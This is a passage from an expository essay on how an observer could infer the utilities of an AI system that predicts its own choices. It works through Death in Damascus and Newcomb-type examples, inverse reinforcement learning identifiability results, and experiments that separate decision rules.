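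The third test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, is the closest to Savage's theory. An agent spends money on claims that each pay $1 in one particular state. The theorem gives the exact condition for its purchases to maximise expected utility with one probability for each state and one utility function for money. Under that utility function, an extra dollar must never be worth more to the agent when it is richer. Andrews says that nobody appears to have applied this kind of test to language models, but he cites work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities that models report don't fully explain their decisions.

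A self-predicting agent could fail the third test even if its utility for money never changed. Suppose the man in Damascus can buy claims that pay out depending on which city the appointment book names. The book is right 90 per cent of the time, his utility for money is logarithmic, and he has $30 to spend each time.

| His act credence in Aleppo | Probability that the book names Aleppo | Price of Aleppo and Damascus claims | Aleppo claims bought | Damascus claims bought |
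|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.8 | $0.75, $0.25 | 32 | 24 |
| 0.125 | 0.2 | $0.25, $0.75 | 24 | 32 |

He buys more of the expensive claim both times. If his probability for Aleppo were fixed, the first purchase would require it to be at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. Andrews's penalty would be 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training to reduce this penalty would push the agent towards keeping one probability throughout, even though its leaning is evidence about the book.

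Andrews warns that a coherent model can still have terrible goals, so he intends the penalties to supplement other training. He also recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since answers given in different roles need not agree. An agent that predicts its own choices would also need its credences about those choices held fixed.

### Can models predict their own choices?

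In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from a record of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, and its predictions remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. They concluded that models have some access to information about themselves that isn't in their training data, though the self-prediction worked only on simple tasks.

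In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage. They asked 21 models questions about grammar and word prediction, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text itself. A model's answers didn't predict its own probabilities any better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The two results may be compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested for introspection without such training.

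An act credence can change an agent's ranking even if it is wrong, provided the agent uses it when evaluating its acts. For an observer trying to infer utilities, whether the agent uses the credence therefore matters more than whether it is accurate. Neither experiment tested whether the model uses its act credences this way. An observer also can't infer the credence from how often the model gives each answer.

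In a related test from the original study of utilities, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to severe reversals. The test measured how much a model would dislike a change in its preferences, but not whether it expected such a change or what it expected to choose.

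### How language models answer Newcomb-like problems

In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues asked models some questions whose answers all decision theorists would accept and others on which they disagree, such as whether to take one box. Verdicts on the disputed questions varied widely between models, but each model was fairly consistent across different types of question. Models that did better on the agreed questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones.

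If that pattern has continued, the far more capable models of 2026 should be more inclined to take one box. But a correlation among the models of 2024 is weak evidence about their successors, whose developers may have trained them differently. A model's answer in a conversation also doesn't show what it would do if someone had really predicted its choice. It might repeat an argument from the philosophical literature and then act on some other basis. Because the questions specify the payoffs, the answers can help reveal a model's decision rule but not its utilities.

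In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose a behavioural test of self-reflection. It uses environments that can simulate an agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical circumstances. They argue that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only if it reflects on itself, so its score measures that ability. A high score would suggest that an agent takes account of its own behaviour, but wouldn't reveal its act credences in any particular choice.

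### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

Results are firmer for agents that learn by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied *value-based* learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They looked mainly at two types. An *ε-greedy* learner chooses the action with the highest estimate, except in a small share ε of trials, when it tries another. A *softmax* learner chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and favours them more strongly as a setting called its temperature falls.

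A learner's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action. In these environments, the reward depends on the policy as well as on the action. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. A single cautious manoeuvre may be safe, but if other drivers know the cars are always cautious, they will cut in front.

Their main theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that each action it still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimates. This is because if some other action were better under the final policy, the learner would eventually find out and change its behaviour.

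In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability p of taking one box, but not what it will do on a given trial. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 5 + 10p

average for the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that converges ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

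This result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicted each action with fixed accuracy, the learner would face an ordinary learning problem. With the original payoffs and 99 per cent accuracy, it would find that taking one box pays far more on average and settle on doing so. The same learning rule can therefore make an agent look like a causal decision theorist with one predictor and an evidential decision theorist with another.

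A learner can also keep taking one box if it stops exploring too early to learn that taking both would pay more. Without continued exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the actions the learner still takes are equally good, which is trivially true if it always takes the same action.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when small changes in the policy have only small effects on the environment, but a learner may never converge to one. In their symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't converge to it, because it always favours one city. They also construct a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges. When its policy is close to the ratifiable one, learning tends to move the policy further away. They also ran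 experiments on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good. Both types of learner kept shifting between actions. The researchers suspect that neither can converge in this game, but haven't proved it.

In an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10 in either city, but being caught in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If p is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected rewards are

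Aleppo: 10 − 5p

Damascus: 10p.

They are equal at p = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one. In simulations with at least 20,000 runs for each cooling rate, softmax learners reliably reached this policy if their temperature fell slowly enough.

An ε-greedy learner would behave differently. Another of Bell and colleagues' theorems covers learners whose policies don't converge but whose long-run action frequencies do. If exploration gradually fades, every action that keeps a positive share must give the same reward when it is certain to be predicted. Here Aleppo gives 5 and Damascus gives 0, so only one city can keep a share. It can't be Damascus, because a learner that usually stays there and sometimes tries Aleppo will find that Aleppo gives 10. If the learner's frequencies settle, it therefore goes to Aleppo almost every time. An observer would see one learner choose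 Aleppo two thirds of the time and another choose it almost always, although both face the same rewards. To infer the rewards from these frequencies, the observer would have to know how each agent learns.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) responds to these problems with a learner that plans for whichever of a range of possible environments gives the lowest expected reward. It reports better worst-case results than classical RL on simple Newcomb-like problems. The learner's choices would be harder to interpret, because an observer would have to separate its caution about the environment from the value it puts on each reward.

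In all of this work on learners, the researchers set the rewards and studied the resulting behaviour, which is the reverse of inferring utilities from choices. They could also calculate the learner's policy exactly at every step. But a policy is a tendency to act, not a belief about how one will act, and the value-based learners in Bell and colleagues' study have no act credences. Their estimates change because the environment responds to their policy, and they learn about that response only through the rewards they receive.

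## How could an observer recover the utilities of an AI that predicts itself?

An observer who infers a self-predicting agent's utilities from its behaviour has to solve for at least four unknowns at once: the agent's outcome utilities, how accurate it believes the predictor is, its act credences (how likely it thinks it is to choose each act) and its decision rule. One record of choices usually fits many combinations of these.

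Suppose an observer puts an AI system in the position of the man in Damascus. A predictor writes down the city it expects the system to choose, and the system wins a prize only if it chooses the other one. Winning nothing is worth 0. Over many trials, the system chooses Aleppo 17 times in every 24. If it is in deliberational equilibrium, and its frequencies match its act credences, the observer can calculate the payoff ratio of the Aleppo prize to the Damascus prize. But the answer depends on how accurate the system thinks the predictor is:

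| Believed accuracy | System's probability that the predictor wrote Aleppo | Payoff ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.708 | 2.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.604 | 1.53 |

Knowing the true accuracy isn't enough, because the system may not believe what the observer tells it about the predictor.

The decision rule matters even more. An evidential decision theorist would choose Aleppo every time, at any accuracy below 1, whether its payoff ratio was 1.01, 2 or 1,000. A system that ignored the predictor could also choose Aleppo 17 times in 24 because it preferred Aleppo and sometimes made mistakes.

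### Experiments that separate the explanations

The observer can learn about the believed accuracy by changing one of the prizes. Offering a half chance of the Aleppo prize halves its value, whatever the prize is worth, provided the system satisfies Independence for simple lotteries like this. The three explanations in the first table then predict different frequencies of choosing Aleppo:

| Believed accuracy | Original prizes | Half chance of the Aleppo prize | 1 in 20 chance of the Aleppo prize |
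|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0 |

The larger change makes it easier to identify a system that thinks the predictor is perfect. A system that thinks the predictor is 90 per cent accurate always expects at least a 10 per cent chance of winning in Damascus. It prefers this to even a 90 per cent chance of winning such a small prize in Aleppo, so it never goes to Aleppo. The observer would learn nothing about the believed accuracy from swapping the two prizes, because the frequency would become 7 in 24 in all three cases.

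The observer can also look for the points at which the system stops choosing both cities. If the original payoff ratio is k, the believed accuracy is r and the observer multiplies the ratio by f, the system regards both cities as live options only while

(1 − r)/r ≤ f × k ≤ r/(1 − r).

Suppose the ratio k is 2 and the accuracy r is 0.9. The lower limit for f is then 1/18 and the upper limit is 4.5. Their product is 1/k² = 1/4, so k = 2. The upper limit divided by the lower is (r/(1 − r))² = 81, so r = 0.9. This method needs only that the system choose each live option some of the time, and the frequencies don't have to match credences.

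An evidential decision theorist has a single switching point instead. If its payoff ratio is 2, it stops choosing Aleppo when the chance of the Aleppo prize falls below one half, at any accuracy below 1. So the observer can find the AI's payoff ratio without knowing the accuracy.

Searching for switching points is efficient because, in general, an observer needs fewer decisions to infer preferences when more of the cases lie close to the point where the choice switches. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) establishes this for yes-or-no decisions. In one of its examples, a doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient for a heart attack whenever the probability of one is above some threshold. That threshold reveals how the doctor weighs a needless treatment against a missed heart attack. If tests always settled the diagnosis, every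 such doctor would make the same decisions, and an observer could not infer the threshold from them.

An observer can use other changes to tell the decision rules apart. The table compares a causal decision theorist in deliberational equilibrium, an evidential decision theorist, and a noisy chooser when the prizes are worth 2 and 1 and the believed accuracy is 0.9. The noisy chooser thinks the predictor is equally likely to have written either city, and its odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in expected utility.

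| Change to the experiment | Causal, in equilibrium | Evidential | Noisy chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Aleppo 71% | Aleppo always | Aleppo 71% |
| Winners receive their prize only half the time | Aleppo 71% | Aleppo always | Aleppo 61% |
| Believed accuracy falls to 0.75 | Aleppo 83% | Aleppo always | Aleppo 71% |
| A third option is worth 0.5 for certain | never takes it | always takes it | takes it 23% of the time |

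Halving the value of both prizes doesn't change the equilibrium, which depends only on the ratio of their values. But the noisy chooser then loses less from each mistake, so it makes mistakes more often.

The third option could be a 50% chance of the Damascus prize, regardless of the prediction. The evidential decision theorist takes it because Aleppo has an evidential value of only 0.2. The causal decision theorist refuses it because, whatever it believes about the predictor, at least one city has a causal expected utility of 2/3 or more. An agent that follows the margin rule would always choose Aleppo in the first three rows, like the evidential decision theorist. But it would refuse the third option, like the causal decision theorist, if it thinks the predictor writes each city equally often when it foresees that option.

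### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

These experiments compare a short list of decision rules, and the system's behaviour can't guarantee that its own rule is on the list. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is trivial, since the planner can ignore the reward function.

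We would normally reject such an explanation as contrived and look for a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. Applied to the system choosing cities, their argument allows three degenerate explanations:

- The system values nothing and has a fixed habit of acting as it does.
- It values doing exactly what it does at each moment, and always chooses what it values most.
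- It dislikes doing exactly what it does at each moment, and always chooses what it values least.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A short program can calculate the behaviour from any explanation, and another short program can write down each degenerate explanation from the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest explanation there is. A realistic account also has to specify the strength of every bias, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that it will be more complex. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic account happened to be very short.)

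An observer can't determine even the direction of the system's preferences by choosing the simplest description of its behaviour. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, because a strange enough planner can fit the new data too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about the rewards or the planner, which they can't learn from behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

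The experiments with prizes rely on several such assumptions, including that the system prefers winning to losing and that it uses the same decision rule when the observer changes a prize. An observer of an AI system may have evidence for these assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, such as the training process, the code and the weights. These could reveal part of the planner directly, though reading a decision rule from a large model's weights would be hard.

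### How small errors in the model affect the result

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) investigates how wrong the inferred reward function can be when the observer's model of the planner is nearly right. The standard inverse reinforcement learning models assume that the agent either chooses optimally or is more likely to choose actions with higher expected reward. In the second kind, where choices are noisy, the observer needn't know how noisy the agent is, because an agent with a different noise level behaves just like one with the assumed level and a rescaled reward function (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

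Other errors matter much more. Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small mistakes about how much the agent discounts the future, or about how likely its actions are to lead to each result, can produce an almost unrelated reward function. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, the worst-case error is at least 0.5. Very small changes in the observed behaviour can also lead to large errors, though Skalse and Abate note in the longer version of their work that this proof relies on reward functions that give all policies nearly the same value.

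A mistake about the predictor's accuracy can have the same effect. Take an evidential decision theorist that believes the predictor is right with probability 0.89. If we add 11 to its utility for losing in Aleppo and subtract 89 from its utility for winning there, the evidential value of Aleppo doesn't change:

0.89 × 11 − 0.11 × 89 = 0.

Two systems that differ in this way make the same choices. But an observer who assumes an accuracy of 0.9 would calculate that the two sets of utilities give Aleppo values that differ by

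0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 89 = 1.

That is ten times the 0.1 difference between the two cities in the original example. The observer sees the same behaviour from both systems and draws the same conclusion about both, so it must be badly wrong about at least one.

This can't happen if the observer knows that losing is worth the same in both cities. In the equilibrium example, where losing is worth 0, the inferred ratio changes only from 1.96 to 2.00 if the observer assumes an accuracy of 0.9 but the system believes it is 0.89. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but this helps only if the true reward function satisfies the restriction.

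The theorems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) don't directly cover environments in which others may predict the agent's actions. The paper leaves these to future work and cites Bell and colleagues' study of learners in them. But we shouldn't expect prediction to make the problem easier. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that if the observer's model omits part of the agent's situation, the inferred reward can include the effects of the agent's beliefs and constraints. An observer who didn't know about the predictor could attribute 17 choices of Aleppo in 24 to a noisy preference for Aleppo. With a standard noise level, the observer would infer a difference in value of ln(17/7), or 0.89, although the system in equilibrium values the two acts equally.

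Studying several environments can help once the observer has a reasonable model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a result on agents whose actions have different effects in different environments. If those effects vary enough, a reward function that fits all the environments also works in new ones, even if other reward functions fit too. Varying the predictor's accuracy might provide enough variation, but the result assumes that the observer knows how the agent's actions affect each environment. For a self-predicting agent, that includes knowing what the agent believes about the predictor.

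### Inferring preferences and biases together

The observer can also treat the planner as one of the unknowns. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave an early method for this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They describe an agent by its utilities, its beliefs, how noisy its choices are, how strongly it discounts the future, and what type of planner it is. They give each combination a prior probability, calculate how likely the observed choices would be under it, and update using Bayes' theorem.

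Two of their planner types differ in how well they predict their own choices. Both discount the future hyperbolically, so a treat becomes much more tempting when it is close. The *Naive* agent doesn't expect its preferences to change. It sets out for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and buys a doughnut when it reaches the shop. The *Sophisticated* agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

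In one example, the agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. A model without this kind of temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because the doughnut shop was a temptation along the route. Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain similar routes, and they gave high ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it.

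The same method could include the predictor. The observer would add the believed accuracy and the decision rule to the list of unknowns. For example, suppose the observer starts out thinking the three explanations in the first table equally likely. The original 17 choices in 24 don't change these probabilities, because all three explanations predict them equally well. The observer then replaces the Aleppo prize with a half chance of it, and the system chooses Aleppo in 50 of 100 trials:

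| Believed accuracy | Payoff ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The trials almost rule out an accuracy of 0.75 but barely distinguish between the other two. Another 100 trials with a 1 in 20 chance of the Aleppo prize would distinguish between them, because a system that thought the predictor was perfect would be almost certain to choose Aleppo at least once.

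This method makes the observer's assumptions explicit, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. The inferred utilities depend on which planners the observer includes and the prior probability it assigns to each. Evans and colleagues' agents predict their own choices only to plan. Their predictions aren't evidence about the state of the world, so a version of the method for Death in Damascus would also need a model of deliberation.

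### When the dependence has a known form

Preferences that depend on choice probabilities don't always make inference difficult. Developers often train language models to earn a high reward while staying close to a *reference policy*, which is usually an earlier version of the model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, include agents of this kind in a broad class of nearly rational decision makers. Such an agent chooses its probabilities π to maximise

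sum over acts A of π(A)R(A) − β × sum over acts A of π(A) ln[π(A)/ref(A)].

R is the reward, ref(A) is the reference policy's probability of A, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from that policy. The second sum is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

At the optimum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from B to A. The move would gain R(A) − R(B) in expected reward, so the penalty must rise by exactly the same amount. This gives

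R(A) − R(B) = β × { ln[π(A)/ref(A)] − ln[π(B)/ref(B)] }.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The inferred difference in reward depends on the reference policy:

| Reference policy (A/B) | Calculation | R(A) − R(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.1 × [ln(1.6) − ln(0.4)] | +0.139 |
| 90/10 | 0.1 × [ln(0.889) − ln(2)] | −0.081 |

In the second case, the agent still usually chooses A, but less often than the reference policy did, so training must have favoured B. An observer who ignored the reference policy would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers A. Using the wrong value of β would only rescale the inferred difference in utility.

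The inference works because the observer knows exactly how the choice probabilities enter the objective. Each reward function also has only one best set of probabilities, so the result can't depend on where the agent started, as it can with the Nice Demon. But the formula applies only if training reached the optimum. Even then, it recovers the reward that shaped the behaviour, which may not be what the trained system values. If the agent never chooses B, the formula gives an infinite difference, which isn't a useful estimate.

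### Asking the system what it expects

Observers may also be able to ask an AI system for its act credences. Studies disagree about how well language models predict their own answers, but an inaccurate prediction could still honestly report what the system believes.

Yamin and colleagues devised a test of whether a model's reported beliefs could be the ones behind its decisions, assuming only a basic restriction on its utilities. They gave language models descriptions of patients, and asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision in another. If the reported probability reflects everything relevant that the model believes, the model's decision should give no further information about the true diagnosis. Its decisions should also shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. They found that the decisions gave extra information, but that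 the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

The first of these tests would fail for a self-predicting system even if its reports were perfect. In equilibrium, when the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, the system honestly reports a probability of 2/3 that the predictor wrote Aleppo. But the predictor wrote Aleppo in 90 per cent of the trials in which the system chose Aleppo, and in only 10 per cent of the others. The choice therefore gives much information that the report doesn't, because the predictor usually foresaw the choice.

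Asking in a separate conversation, the usual precaution, keeps the question from influencing the decision, but the system may have different act credences in the two conversations. Asking during deliberation would measure the right credence but might change it. An observer could ask some copies of the system during deliberation and leave others alone, then check whether the two groups choose Aleppo equally often.

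It may be most useful to ask the system for its probability q that the predictor wrote Aleppo, rather than about its own choice. In equilibrium, the payoff ratio is q/(1 − q), so a report of 2/3 gives a ratio of 2. The observer needn't know how accurate the system believes the predictor is, or what probability the system assigns to its own choice. If the system is a causal decision theorist that hasn't reached equilibrium, the report still bounds the ratio. For example, if the system chooses Aleppo when q is 2/3, the ratio is at least 2.

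### Removing the predictor

The observer can also measure the utilities where self-prediction makes no difference. The system chooses a city, and the observer then uses a physical random device to decide which city wins. The system's choice is no evidence about the winning city, so causal and evidential decision theorists rank the acts the same way. The observer can vary the chance of receiving each prize, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and find a payoff ratio of 2.

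With the predictor back in place, the observer can use this ratio to find the believed accuracy. A causal decision theorist with a ratio of 2 is in equilibrium when q is 2/3. If it chooses Aleppo 17 times in 24,

(1 − r) + (2r − 1) × 17/24 = 2/3,

and the only solution is r = 0.9. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the same approach for a medical agent with a known utility function. The observer varies the probability of a hidden condition, finds the point at which the agent switches treatments, and solves for the agent's beliefs about how well the treatments work.

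This assumes that the utilities are the same in both settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, give some reason to doubt that. They estimated language models' preferences in three games where individual and group interests conflict, allowing for short-sighted planning, repetition and random errors. They also estimated the same preferences from 15 standard behavioural economics tests. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, but decision models fitted to one game had some success in predicting behaviour in the others. An observer should therefore keep the version without a predictor as similar as possible to the original, with the same prizes, wording and number of options.

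### How much do bets distort the choice?

Bets can supply further data, but a bet on the system's own act gives it a reason to do that act. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the system receives a side payment worth s whenever it chooses Aleppo. A bet that pays s if it chooses Aleppo has the same effect once the system owns it. With the original payoffs and an accuracy of 0.9, the cities tie when

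1.7 − 2.4p + s = 0,

so the equilibrium credence in Aleppo is (1.7 + s)/2.4, up to a maximum of 1.

| Side payment | Equilibrium credence in Aleppo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.708 |
| 0.01 | 0.713 |
| 0.1 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 |
| 0.7 or more | 1 |

A stake of 0.01 changes the credence by only about 0.004, far less than the sampling error in 100 trials. Small stakes distort the credence less, but they give the system little reason to bet carefully.

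The observer can also put the distortion to use. In general, if the prizes are worth a in Aleppo and d in Damascus, the equilibrium condition is

a − (1 − r)(a + d) + s = (2r − 1)(a + d)p.

The observer can measure how often the AI chooses Aleppo at several known values of s, and so find that (2r − 1)(a + d) is 2.4 and that a − (1 − r)(a + d) is 1.7. These are two equations in three unknowns. If the trials without a predictor have shown that a is twice d, the only solution is a = 2, d = 1 and r = 0.9. The stakes must be large, since sampling error would hide the effect of small ones. The calculation also assumes, again, that frequencies match credences.

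For a causal decision theorist, a bet on what the predictor wrote avoids the distortion altogether. Suppose the bet pays t if the predictor wrote Aleppo. It adds t × q to the value of each city, so the difference between their values stays the same. In equilibrium the system will buy the bet at any price below 2/3 of the prize, so the observer again infers a payoff ratio of 2. The observer has to offer the bet before the system settles on a city, because a system that has just picked Aleppo is 90 per cent sure that the predictor wrote Aleppo.

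The same bet does distort an evidential decision theorist's choice. It adds 0.9t to the evidential value of Aleppo and only 0.1t to that of Damascus, because choosing Aleppo is a sign that the bet will pay.
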